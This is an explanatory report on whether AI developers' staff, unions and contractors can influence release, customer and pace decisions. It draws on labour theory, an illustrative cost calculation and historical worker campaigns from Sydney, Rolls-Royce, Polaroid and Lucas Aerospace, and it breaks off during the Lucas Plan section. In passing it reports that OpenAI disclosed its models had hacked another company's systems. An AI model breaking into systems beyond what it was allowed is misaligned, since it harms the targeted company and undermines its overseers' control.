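# Whether tech workers' unions and non-safety staff can influence AI development decisions

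## What would it mean for staff to influence an AI company's decisions?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general AI models. Each has thousands of staff, but a few executives and directors decide what the company builds, when to release it to the public and which customers may use it. Some other employees have tried to influence those decisions by signing petitions, stopping work, resigning in public and, more recently, joining unions. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that 1,200 staff at Google DeepMind's London office will soon vote on a union whose organisers want the right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds.

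### Who works at an AI developer

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 twenty-one months earlier, according to a stock-market filing reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tetley's (2026) *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*. Palazzolo's organisation chart, *OpenAI*, still listed roughly 4,500 in mid-July.

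Job advertisements give a rough idea of what these people do. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the open roles at the leading developers in early March 2026. The largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI was "go-to-market" (sales and related work), which made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Research made up only 12% and 7%. Many of the sales jobs are technical. A forward deployed engineer, for instance, helps customers fit the model into their businesses. Other advertisements were for product managers, chip designers, data-centre engineers and lawyers to negotiate data-centre contracts.

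Job advertisements show where a company wants to grow rather than who already works there, and a single listing can lead to ten hires or none. DeepMind also differs from the other two because Google's existing sales organisation sells its Gemini models. Still, AI companies are clearly no longer staffed almost entirely by researchers.

Non-safety staff are everyone outside the safety research and risk teams, from the engineer who keeps the chatbot running to the person who answers customers' complaints. Safety staff are a minority with an unusual job. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) described Anthropic's search for specialists in particular kinds of harm, who test the models for dangerous weaknesses before release, at salaries in the mid to upper $200,000s. This difference matters for influence because finding reasons to hold a model back is part of a safety tester's job, while a sales engineer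 who finds one has to raise it in addition to their normal work, and doing so may conflict with their sales targets.

Contract workers work on a company's products or premises, but a supplier or agency employs them. They include many security guards, content moderators and data labellers (people who write, rank or correct the examples from which a model learns). Denain and Hutcheson found no dedicated labelling jobs on the hiring pages of OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, but found 27 openings for work on human data at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They noted that the other developers tend to outsource labelling or hire for it less visibly.

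When Google employees walked out over sexual harassment in 2018, more than half of the company's workforce was on contract or temporary terms, with lower pay, fewer benefits and a greater risk of retaliation for reporting harassment, according to the magazine Logic. That figure is old and covers all of Google, so the share in AI work today may differ. The historian Margaret O'Mara, speaking on the radio programme Science Friday, compared tech work to an iceberg whose visible part is the white-collar staff. Contract workers who object to an AI system have difficulty influencing it because the firm that pays them usually has no power over the system, and the firm with that power can reply that they are somebody else's employees.

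### The decisions at issue

Of the thousands of decisions an AI developer makes each week, only a handful matter to anyone outside the company. One is what to train and build. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI was advertising seven robotics jobs and fifteen for a consumer device, while Anthropic's job advertisements pointed mainly to improvements in its existing products.

An AI company also has to choose how fast to develop AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a plan to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, with no intention of slowing down unless the rest of the industry does too. An employee who thinks that pace is reckless is objecting to the core of the business plan, which is much harder to change than a single contract.

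Deployment means releasing a system or supplying it to a particular customer for a particular use. Companies have to decide when a model has done well enough in testing to release, who may use it and for what. OpenAI and Anthropic each had ten open roles selling to federal, defence, state or local government when Denain and Hutcheson looked, so decisions about customers and uses come up routinely. The DeepMind union was motivated largely by concern about the Israeli military's use of the company's technology.

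The remaining decision is how much money, staff and computing time to devote to safety. It is easy to overlook because companies rarely announce it. A company can keep all its public commitments and still give its safety team too few people to do the work well.

Formal authority over these decisions sits at the top of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusually elaborate arrangement. A trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects the majority of the board. A company that the seven co-founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Employees other than the founders will get a special class of share that carries a vote "only on certain limited matters". That is more than most companies offer, and Mowshowitz reads the arrangement as allowing the founders and employees together to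 overrule the trust. But the employees could not do so alone, and the arrangement gives them no vote on release dates or customers.

### Unions, and the other ways of pressing an employer

A union is an organisation of workers that acts for its members in dealings with employers. Anyone can join one, but membership alone does not oblige the employer to negotiate. The union first needs recognition, which is the employer's acceptance that the union bargains for a particular group of its workers, called the bargaining unit. Some employers agree to this voluntarily, while others do so only after a public body orders it, typically based on a vote or a count of members. The boundary of the unit is often disputed, since a union that is strong among engineers may be weak once the unit includes sales staff. After recognition, the two sides begin collective bargaining, in which they negotiate an agreement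 that covers everyone in the unit, including non-members.

In a recent example, the union at the University of California applied to the state's labour board in May 2026 to add 2,100 people to its unit of IT staff, for a total of 8,400. *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America* (Belasco, 2026), written by one of those workers, lists what their contract provides: better pay, protection against unilateral layoffs, support for remote work, and the ability to bargain over the deployment of AI. Because the university is a user of AI, its staff have won a say over the tools introduced in their own workplace, which is different from a say over what OpenAI trains.

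Union organizing at Meta was at a much earlier stage in June 2026. One employee told Tech Policy Press about working with United Tech and Allied Workers, a British union branch, and said union recognition required 500 sign-ups. After a few weeks, hundreds had signed up.

Workers can also act without a union, and the usual methods differ mainly in what they cost and whom. A petition is a signed demand. Everyone goes on working, so the employer loses nothing directly, though it learns how many people are unhappy and may read about it in the press. In a walkout, staff leave their work together for a short time, often a few hours, to make a grievance visible. A strike is a refusal to work that continues for a set period or until the employer gives way. Here the lost work is itself the pressure, and the strikers normally give up their pay for as long as it lasts. (A long walkout and a short strike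 can be hard to tell apart.)

Resignation is different because a worker can do it alone and it uses up all their leverage at once. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher who had taken part in the union effort, resigned because she believed that the company's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated decisions to kill. She then spoke publicly about her reasons. Someone who resigns may be able to say things that colleagues cannot, but can no longer withhold work or vote in the union ballot.

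### How few computing workers are in a union

In the United States, 3.7% of workers in "computer and mathematical occupations" belonged to a union in 2025, the same percentage as the year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). That is 239,000 of about 6.5 million people. Including nonmembers who work under a union contract, the share was 4.4%. Membership was 10.0% among all employees, 5.9% in the private sector, and 2.5% in sales, the field in which Anthropic and OpenAI were advertising the most jobs.

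These are survey estimates, and the 2025 figures exclude October because of a government shutdown. The estimates also include programmers at banks, hospitals and public universities. The Bureau gives no separate rate for AI developers, and I would be surprised if theirs were higher.

 

Pay partly explains this. Across the economy, full-time union members earn a median of $1,404 a week, compared with $1,174 for non-members. In computing, members earn less than non-members, $1,665 compared with $2,045. The Bureau warns that these comparisons do not account for differences in industry, age and region, so they do not show that joining a union lowers pay. But they suggest why the usual argument for joining, higher pay, is less persuasive to software engineers.

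Staff who hold shares or stock options also have a direct interest in the company's growth, including growth that comes from a deployment they dislike. Steinhorn traces the industry's habit of paying staff partly in stock to Hewlett-Packard in the late 1930s. In mid-2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than their holders would have to pay to exercise them, though IBTimes UK notes that the filing does not show how that wealth is divided among individuals.

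Workers' self-image also matters. In an interview with the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, union organiser Marybeth Seitz-Brown compared tech workers with the New York Times journalists who first organised in the 1930s and often saw themselves as professionals with little in common with other workers. The image of the pampered engineer never fit most tech workers. KQED had earlier reported that the majority work outside Silicon Valley and that many face stagnant pay, temporary contracts and the threat of outsourcing.

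Tech workers seem to be growing more interested in organising. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions*, from October 2026, names AI and the US immigration agency ICE as new reasons for staff to organise, and profiles a Google product manager who began organising over the use of the company's technology in Gaza. But Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting*, from the same month, argues that AI has helped erode the power these workers held only a few years ago.

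### What counts as influence

By a strict test, staff have influenced a decision if it changed, it probably would not have changed without them, and the change lasted. A contract ending after staff object to it is not enough to show influence, because the company might have ended it anyway.

Whether a decision changed is usually the easiest part to establish. The company has to do something other than what it had planned. A partial change counts, such as a narrower contract or a release postponed while the company fixes what the staff were worried about. A meeting with executives, a new ethics committee or a warm reply to a petition does not.

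Determining what would have happened without staff pressure is much harder. Companies abandon projects because the projects lose money, a regulator objects, a customer leaves, or the press reports on them. Staff protests tend to coincide with these pressures, and sometimes prompt the press coverage. Executives' explanations help only a little, since a company may credit its employees to please them or deny their influence to discourage further protest. Better evidence comes from internal documents, the order of events, and comparison with similar companies where staff did not protest, but even this supports only a judgement of probability.

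There is no natural cut-off for how long a change must last to count as influence. A company that drops a military project and signs a similar one the next year has changed very little. The case is harder if the company keeps its new policy for a decade and then abandons it under different leaders, but it seems fairer to say that the staff had influence and later lost it.

The test can miss staff influence when managers never propose a project because they expect an outcry, since this leaves almost no trace. A count of visible victories will therefore probably understate staff influence somewhat. The test also concerns the employer's decision, not the wider outcome. If Google turns down a contract under staff pressure and a rival takes it, Google's staff have succeeded by this measure, even though the customer still gets its AI system.

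Influence over decisions is also distinct from influence over pay and conditions, and Liguori's resignation illustrates the difference. She made public a clause in DeepMind's contracts that bars researchers for life from disparaging the company. According to Steinhorn, whose account relies largely on Liguori and the union's supporters, the company is now looking to amend those clauses retroactively. That would be a real gain, and the publicity probably prompted it. But the clause is a condition of employment, and Steinhorn reports no comparable change to the military contracts over which Liguori left.

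According to DeepMind employees, management's legal argument is that staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. How far the law supports this position depends on the country.

In practice, the line between working conditions and company decisions is not always clear. The right to refuse a project, which the DeepMind organisers want in their agreement, is on its face a working condition because it protects an individual from having to do a particular job. The company can reassign the work if a few engineers refuse, but it cannot carry out the project if everyone with the necessary skills does.

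## Which staff have leverage, and how long will it last?

How many people it takes to stop a project depends on their jobs. A few engineers who know how to maintain a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) may be enough, while an AI company could probably lose several hundred support agents and still launch on time. Sociologists have studied such differences for decades, mostly in factories, ports and railways.

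### Where workers' power comes from

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, distinguished structural power from associational power. Workers have structural power simply because of their place in the economy, for instance when employers are short of people like them. They gain associational power by forming organisations such as unions, political parties and works councils (elected bodies of employees with legal rights to information and consultation). One engineer can have a lot of structural power, but associational power requires many workers who are organised enough to act together.

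Beverly Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003), a history of labour unrest since 1870, further divides structural power into two types. Marketplace bargaining power comes from scarce skills, low unemployment or the ability to live without a wage. Workplace bargaining power comes from a position in a tightly linked production process, where a stoppage at one point halts work far beyond it.

Workers can become easier to replace while gaining more power to disrupt production, as happened with the assembly line. The line made many craft skills obsolete and let employers hire people with little or no factory experience. But a small group at the right point on the line could now stop a whole plant, and a strike at a plant that made a key part could stop the company's production. Observers at the time were certain that the assembly line would destroy the labour movement. According to Silver, opinion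 changed only after workers had unionised the mass-production industries.

In Wright's model, employers do best when workers are disorganised and do worse as a union grows. Past some threshold, however, a strong union starts to benefit employers because it helps with problems that companies cannot solve separately, such as training enough skilled workers. If this holds for AI, developers will probably fight a union hardest when it is strong enough to obstruct them but too weak to help them. One problem they cannot solve separately is the pace of development, since each fears falling behind. A union with members at every developer could in principle help police an agreement to slow down, but no union is close to having that reach.

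Experts also have public credibility. Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of specialists whose recognised knowledge gives them authority on policy. In April 2018, 50 researchers pledged not to collaborate with any part of KAIST, a South Korean technical university, because they feared that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said that it would not work on such weapons. The signatories did not work at KAIST, so their pressure came from their standing in the field. It is unclear whether they changed a decision, since KAIST may never have planned to build the weapons.

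More recently, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that this departure drove a wave of public anxiety about AI, and that within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were urging a slower pace. But OpenAI had also disclosed that month that its models had hacked another company's systems, so it is hard to tell how much of this Coxon caused.

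In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, such as resigning in protest, from voice, which means staying and trying to change the organisation. A believable threat of exit gives managers a reason to listen, which is why OpenAI staff gained leverage by threatening to leave together in 2023. Actual exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most, like Sofia Liguori at DeepMind, are often the first to leave.

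### The case that scarcity gives staff power

Belfield surveyed the AI community's activism between 2013 and 2019 and concluded that it owed its successes to a shared culture and to high demand for a limited supply of talent. He opened with a 2019 remark by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who said "There aren't enough researchers to go around" and advised researchers to vote with their feet. As evidence of scarcity, Belfield cited salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for specialists with little or no industry experience. Estimates of the size of the talent pool were much less useful because they ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 people.

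Belfield also thought staff gained leverage because their products needed constant upkeep and companies such as Google depended on the goodwill of ordinary consumers. Many seemed willing to act. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. Their main obstacles were the lack of unions and the widespread use of non-disclosure agreements.

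Scarcity alone cannot explain the different outcomes in Belfield's survey. After staff objected, Google said in 2018 that it would not renew a Pentagon contract, but campaigns that year at other technology companies against work for US immigration agencies did not succeed as clearly. Engineers were in demand at all of these companies, so something else must have made the difference, perhaps the value of the contract or the number of people who objected.

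Belfield was unsure how long the advantage would last. Universities were training more specialists, and newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might be less united. He also warned that companies might shift from research towards putting AI into use, which takes skills that are easier to find. The large share of sales jobs in the developers' recent advertisements suggests that this has partly happened. Belfield did not discuss whether AI systems might do the researchers' own work. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) repeats the argument from scarcity as a reason to expect collective action from AI workers.

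### Leverage by occupation

Researchers have the scarcest skills. Garrison Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that they can command billion-dollar pay packages. People at DeepMind's London office told Steinhorn that the company has had no layoffs in years because management worries so much about losing staff. The technology also changes so quickly that a model may be out of date before a new recruit has learned to work on it. But a researcher who stops work today mostly affects a model that is months from release, so the company can withstand a short strike without losing sales.

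Infrastructure engineers, who keep training runs and public services working, are less famous, but their absence could matter sooner. They most closely resemble Silver's assembly-line workers. Liguori told Steinhorn that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance and that their makers could not withstand a strike, though she was not predicting one. A one-day stoppage might still have little effect, because engineers design such systems to run unattended for a while.

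Product managers and sales staff are closer to the revenue, and may be the first to learn what a customer wants a model for. They are easier to replace individually, since many more people have sold software than have trained a frontier model. Their best chance of influence is probably to refuse as a group to work with a particular customer. This could work well on classified government projects, where replacements would need a security clearance before starting.

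Support staff have little marketplace power, because a company can train new people fairly quickly and AI can answer many routine questions. But they read users' complaints, so they could be credible witnesses if a product is hurting people.

Contract raters, who compare and correct a model's answers, have the least leverage. If they object, the AI company can ask their supplier for replacements or switch suppliers. The Tech Workers Coalition, a grassroots group, has long stressed that a researcher with a doctorate has much more power than someone doing small paid tasks online. Contract workers' campaigns therefore have to rely more on numbers, timing and publicity.

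### When does it pay a company to give in?

Belfield borrows a definition of bargaining power from labour economics. A side is strong if it can make a failure to agree expensive for the other while escaping or bearing its own losses. On this view a company concedes when

expected cost of departures + delay + bad publicity > value of the disputed decision.

Suppose staff object to a contract that would bring the company $200 million in profit. All figures here are illustrative. The table compares 50 scarce engineers threatening to quit, 500 replaceable contractors leaving one by one, and the same 500 contractors stopping work together just before a launch.

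| Expected cost of refusing | 50 engineers | 500 contractors, one by one | 500 contractors, together before a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures | 20 × $5m = $100m | 200 × $10,000 = $2m | 200 × $10,000 = $2m |
| Delay, at $50m a week | 50% chance of 4 weeks = $100m | 10% chance of 1 week = $5m | 60% chance of 4 weeks = $120m |
| Lost business of $200m | 10% chance = $20m | 5% chance = $10m | 40% chance = $80m |
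| Total | $220m | $17m | $202m |

The company narrowly gives in to the engineers but ignores the contractors who leave separately. There are ten times as many of these contractors, but they have less than a tenth of the engineers' effect. When the contractors stop work together at a bad moment for the company, they cost it about as much as the engineers do, even though each contractor is still cheap to replace.

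The engineers' threat also has to be believable. If managers think only 10 would quit and the chance of a delay is 25%, the total falls to $120 million and the company keeps the contract. If the contract is worth $1 billion, none of these groups can stop the contract. The calculation also leaves out precedent. Managers who expect one concession to encourage further demands may refuse even when refusing costs more than the contract is worth.

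### What share ownership does

Wright's model assumes, for simplicity, that no workers own stock. Many workers at AI developers do, and their holdings affect their leverage in more than one way.

Unvested shares make it expensive to leave, because staff receive them only if they meet certain conditions, usually by staying. IBTimes UK reports that staff could already exercise about half of Anthropic's outstanding options, by paper value, in mid-2026, while the rest were still conditional. Employers can also use stock to keep staff who threaten to leave. According to Lovely, when DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

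Shares that staff can sell have the opposite effect, because a person with several million dollars in the bank can afford to be fired. Silver counted the means to live without a wage as a form of marketplace power. In April 2026, selected Anthropic shareholders, including current and former employees, could sell shares in a deal worth about $4.66 billion in total.

Stock-market listings will put more staff in this position. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Elon Musk's SpaceX listed in June, that Anthropic filed in October and that OpenAI should follow in 2027. Anthropic's filing would let eligible staff transfer up to 10% of the shares it covers on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Until then, staff and their managers have a strong reason to avoid a scandal that could lower the share price, so a company may be most willing to settle a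 dispute quietly in the months before it lists.

Share ownership also probably does more to discourage campaigns against the pace of AI development than campaigns against a single customer. Take an engineer with $10 million in shares, half of them unvested. If a disputed contract would raise the company's value by 0.1%, stopping it would cost the engineer $10,000, far less than the $5 million at risk from quitting or being fired. But if slowing AI development would cut the company's value by a fifth, success would cost the engineer $2 million.

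### Is AI workers' power near its peak?

In May 2026, Lovely argued that researchers at the leading AI companies are irreplaceable for now but are working to make themselves obsolete. If they succeed, they will lose their leverage before everyone else does.

AI has taken over much more of the work since then. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the scale Anthropic uses to rate how automated its research and development tasks are. At the second-highest level, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with a person overseeing it. The share of work that had reached that level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% by August. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. EconoTimes'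 *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI was already generating 75% of Google's new code in April, subject to engineers' approval.

Junior engineers seem to have lost leverage already. Their share of Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Inc. Russia reports that their share of all the company's technical staff fell from 21% at the start of 2025 to 14%. Because total headcount grew more than fivefold in roughly the same period, Anthropic probably employs more junior engineers than before. But it depends on them less, and a junior engineer's threat to leave is less of a worry than it was a few years ago.

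The evidence is more mixed for senior staff. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured. It still depends on people to decide what to do and to judge the results, and it produces so much text that reading and organising it has become a job in itself. Human attention is now one of the main limits on how much the company gets done. Time in meetings rose 20% per employee, and staff repeatedly said they needed to agree things face to face.

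This could give the remaining people more workplace power, much as the assembly line did. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. The agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, though some of that may only be sessions that people left open during breaks. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If the people who direct the agents stopped work together, a lot of other work would stop too.

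The company could also cover for strikers more easily. Managers at Anthropic now make twice as many code contributions as before, and Claude lets people without technical training build software. In the worked example, suppose that managers and AI together cut the possible delay from four weeks to one. The cost of refusing the engineers falls from $220 million to $145 million, and the company keeps its contract. If each week of delay has meanwhile become four times as expensive, the total returns to $220 million. Such an increase is quite possible, given that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024.

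Automation may also affect organising. In a study of its own engineers, Anthropic found that they first asked Claude the questions they used to ask colleagues, and some reported fewer chances to collaborate. People who rarely talk to each other are harder to organise, although extra meetings may make up for some of this.

Layoffs elsewhere in the technology industry make quitting less attractive, because dissenters face more competition for other jobs. They also make staff more interested in unions. Steinhorn links growing interest at Meta, Google and Microsoft to layoffs, job insecurity and surveillance at work. Staff therefore tend to want a union most when they have become easier to replace. Those who lose their jobs can still help. In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* describes workers who were fired for dissent and are still organising years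 later.

Lovely's claim fits junior engineers best, and their leverage has probably peaked. The claim looks premature for the senior staff who choose the experiments and check the results. They still have a lot of leverage, and it may be growing, but AI's share of the work is rising so quickly that they should not count on keeping that leverage for years.

The DeepMind organisers seem to share this view. They told Steinhorn that the time to unionise is now, before companies can claim that researchers too are replaceable. An agreement won while their skills are scarce could still protect them once AI can do much of their work, at least until the agreement comes up for renegotiation.

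## Have workers in other industries changed what their employers made or sold?

In the early 1970s, the builders' labourers' union in Sydney stopped dozens of building projects because local people objected to them. Its members put up scaffolding, fixed steel and carried bricks. They ranked at the bottom of their industry and had little of the scarcity or prestige that gives AI researchers their leverage. Workers at Rolls-Royce, Polaroid and Lucas Aerospace also tried in that decade to change what their employers made or sold, with mixed results. These four campaigns are famous, and film-makers and historians seldom cover refusals that quickly collapsed, so the four probably make such efforts look more successful than they usually are.

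### The green bans in Sydney

The New South Wales Builders Labourers' Federation had about 11,000 members, who did the unskilled and semi-skilled work on building sites. Its leaders believed in "the social responsibility of labour", which *Much more than green bans* (Burgmann and Burgmann, 2011) explains as workers' right to insist that their labour not be used in harmful ways. From 1971 the union acted on this idea by refusing to work on particular projects. Jack Mundey, its secretary, later called these refusals green bans.

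The first ban protected Kelly's Bush, harbourside bushland where the developer A.V. Jennings wanted to build luxury houses. A committee of local women had campaigned against the houses since September 1970, but the state government rezoned the land for housing anyway. The women then asked the union for help, but it would not act without local support. According to the National Museum of Australia's *First green bans*, more than 600 people came to a public meeting, the union imposed its ban on 17 June 1971, and Jennings had to sell the land to the local council.

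Finding other labourers for this one site would not have helped Jennings much, because the building unions had threatened to stop all of its projects in Sydney. According to *Taming the concrete jungle* (Thomas, 1973), a history that the union published, the unions would have left the unfinished buildings as memorials to Kelly's Bush.

A state authority planned to redevelop The Rocks, Sydney's oldest colonial district, for about $500 million, with towers of 40 and 50 storeys, and told tenants in part of the area to leave. Residents asked for a union ban on the work and got one. When the authority sent in bulldozers on 24 January 1972, about 30 local people, mostly women, sat down in front of them and called the unions. The union whose members drove the bulldozers then joined the ban. Hogg argues in *Green Bans Forever* that these drivers were instrumental in preventing demolition across the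 city because they controlled its bulldozers. In April 1973 the residents published their own plan for The Rocks, drawn up with help from architects. The union lifted its ban the next year, after the high-rise buildings had been dropped from the official scheme, according to the Commons Library's *Green Bans Timeline*.

Historians generally count more than 40 green bans between 1971 and 1975, but they disagree about the value of the banned projects. Hogg puts it at $3 billion, New Matilda's *The Green Bans That Saved Sydney* (2011) at more than $4 billion, and Burgmann and Burgmann at $5 billion in mid-1970s prices. The Commons Library lists 54 bans, but it seems to count one building twice and includes disputes unrelated to the environment, such as a ban in support of a student expelled from a university college for being gay. The dollar figures overstate what developers lost, since some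 projects went ahead in another form or place. For instance, the state government built the Opera House car park on a site that did not threaten the Botanic Gardens.

Many of the protected places still exist, including Centennial Park and several historic buildings in the business district. But the Newcastle Hotel, a pub near The Rocks, was eventually demolished, and Victoria Street in the inner city lost its low-cost housing, though it kept some of its historic features.

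The union also had to choose between allies over Victoria Street. In 1973 the National Trust, a conservation body whose requests the union often granted, backed a $20 million redevelopment there. The local residents' group opposed it because it lacked low-cost rental housing, and the union sided with the residents. Hogg shows that press critics presented this as a small interest group holding up the whole community.

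Developers tried to break the bans with non-union labour, and police repeatedly arrested Mundey and other leaders on building sites, but the bans held. The Sydney branch was more vulnerable to its own national union. Armstrong (2020) recounts what happened in *The NSW BLF*, a history that openly sides with the branch. Employers had the courts deregister the national union in June 1974, so it lost its official standing. In October the national secretary, Norm Gallagher, set up a rival branch in Sydney, and builders sacked labourers who refused to join it. On 24 March 1975 a mass meeting voted to give in and join.

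Murphy (2026), in *Norman Leslie (Norm) Gallagher (1931–1999)*, attributes the takeover to a feud between two communist parties and to Gallagher's need to regain the union's registration. Reason in Revolt, an archive of Australian radicalism, adds that employers' groups funded the takeover.

Gallagher lifted the bans, but most of the sites survived. New Matilda credits a building slump and the state government that took office in 1976, which passed heritage and planning laws. The union had delayed work on the sites long enough for others to protect them permanently.

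The Kelly's Bush ban meets every part of the strict test of influence. The state had already allowed the houses, the ban stopped them, and in 1983 the government permanently reserved the land for public use. The union has a weaker claim to have saved places that developers might have abandoned in the slump anyway.

### The Chilean engines at East Kilbride

The Sydney labourers needed bulldozer drivers to make some of their bans effective. Workers at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, near Glasgow, controlled the bottleneck themselves. By 1973 their plant was the only one in the world that serviced the engines of the Hawker Hunter, the main jet of Chile's air force, according to Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* (2018). Chilean pilots flew Hunters in the military coup that brought General Augusto Pinochet to power that September. A few days later Robert Somerville, a shop steward (a workplace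 union representative), proposed a motion condemning the new regime, and a union meeting at the plant passed it.

Many unions condemned the coup in Chile, but few had members who worked on Chilean military equipment. According to Voice for Arran, an engine inspector named Bob Fulton told colleagues in 1974 that a Chilean engine had arrived and that he had refused to let it through. They joined him and would not work on any of the Chilean engines.

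Accounts differ on how the boycott ended. The Herald (2018), which met Fulton and three other former stewards, reports that the refusal lasted four years, until the engines disappeared from the factory overnight in 1978. Workers' Liberty, a socialist group, says managers, the Labour government and union officials eventually pressed the workers into giving up. Even then, the workers fitted the bolts loosely and stored the engines outside with no protection against corrosion.

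The boycott's effect on the Chilean air force is also uncertain. Left Foot Forward's *A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years* (2015) gives its estimate in the title, while Jacobin says the boycott grounded most of the force. Both estimates date from about four decades later and come from sympathetic publications. According to the STUC, Scotland's union federation, the workers never knew what effect they were having. Chile gave three of them its highest honour for foreign civilians in 2015, but this gesture of gratitude doesn't establish how many planes were grounded.

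Rolls-Royce may never have decided to stop serving Chile. For several years its decision hardly mattered, because the company could not finish the job without these workers and had no other plant to send it to. The refusal probably also did little harm to either side, because the factory would still have had plenty of other engines to repair. More than 20 air forces flew the Hunter, according to *Nae Pasaran*, a page about the documentary of that name.

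### Polaroid and South Africa

Caroline Hunter, a chemist at Polaroid in Massachusetts, and Ken Williams, a photographer there, had much less to withhold. In 1970 they discovered by chance that the South African government was using Polaroid equipment to make photographs for passbooks, the identity documents that black South Africans had to carry at all times. They spent two weeks of evenings in the library researching the system, according to Science Friday's *How Two African-American Employees Exposed Polaroid’s Role In Apartheid South Africa*. A passbook determined where its holder could live, work and travel, and anyone without one risked a heavy fine or up to a month in jail. *100 Demonstrate Against Polaroid* cites the company's own statistics, which put its share of passbook pictures that year at 20%.

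Hunter and Williams founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement. About 200 people, many of them Polaroid workers, came to its first rally on 8 October 1970, according to Dissent's *When Polaroid Workers Fought Apartheid*. Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid* reprinted the group's three demands: that Polaroid leave South Africa completely, announce this in the United States and South Africa at the same time, and give its South African profits to African liberation groups.

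Polaroid refused to meet Hunter and Williams. On 27 October the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement called for a worldwide boycott of Polaroid products until the company stopped all sales to South Africa. Google staff also pressed their employer to drop a customer in the 2018 dispute over Project Maven, but Hunter and Williams relied much more on the public. Polaroid would have lost very little if two people had stopped working, but it sold cameras to millions of consumers who could refuse to buy them.

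Polaroid defended its presence in South Africa as a force for good. Boston University's *The US Responds to Apartheid* (2013) says executives and protesters agreed that the company's business there would affect apartheid, but disagreed about whether the effect would be good or bad. According to Collective Action in Tech, a database of protests by technology workers, the company also surveilled and threatened the protesters and ran a publicity campaign to improve its image.

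In February 1971 Polaroid suspended Hunter and a colleague, Clyde Walton. It accused them of a "deliberate campaign calculated to damage the well-being of a company", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Officials Suspend Blacks Leading Boycott*. By March it had fired Hunter.

The campaign continued after Hunter lost her job. She and Williams testified to Congress in 1971, and the wider movement later targeted General Motors and Barclays Bank. Polaroid withdrew from South Africa in 1977, according to Democracy Now! (2013). Hunter told WGBH, in *How a Cambridge Woman's Campaign Against Polaroid Weakened Apartheid* (2013), that the boycott eventually led to the movement to withdraw investment from the country.

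Many other pressures could have affected Polaroid's decision over those seven years, so the withdrawal cannot be credited to the workers alone. But Polaroid was not just following a general retreat, since 312 American companies were doing business in South Africa in 1977, according to Facing History and Ourselves' *What Is Ethical?*, which calls Polaroid "the Apple of its day". A fashionable consumer brand had more to lose from a boycott than a supplier of industrial parts, and Polaroid had faced one for longer than any other American company. The workers probably brought the withdrawal forward, but it is unclear by how much.

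### The Lucas Plan

Workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components, were much better organised than those at Polaroid and had a more ambitious aim, which was to get the company to make different products.

Lucas Aerospace announced restructuring and job cuts in 1974, when about half of its output went to military contracts, according to MayDay Rooms' *Lucas Plan*. Mc Loughlin's *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* counts some 5,000 redundancies across thirteen sites. The workers already had a "combine committee" of shop stewards from different sites, which represented both manual workers and technical staff. Its members accused management of lobbying for defence orders ahead of civilian work.

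The committee sent a questionnaire to every branch of the company and received thousands of replies, according to *The Redirection of Production*. It assembled about 150 proposals from these, including wind turbines and hybrid power packs. Mike Cooley, a steward in London, asked why the industry that had built Concorde could not provide elderly people with cheap heating, when 980 Londoners had died of cold in a single winter.

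The stewards published their *Corporate Plan* in January 1976. Its main purpose was to protect members' jobs by giving them other products to make if the company cut back further. It included market analysis and a detailed account of the firm's skills and equipment.

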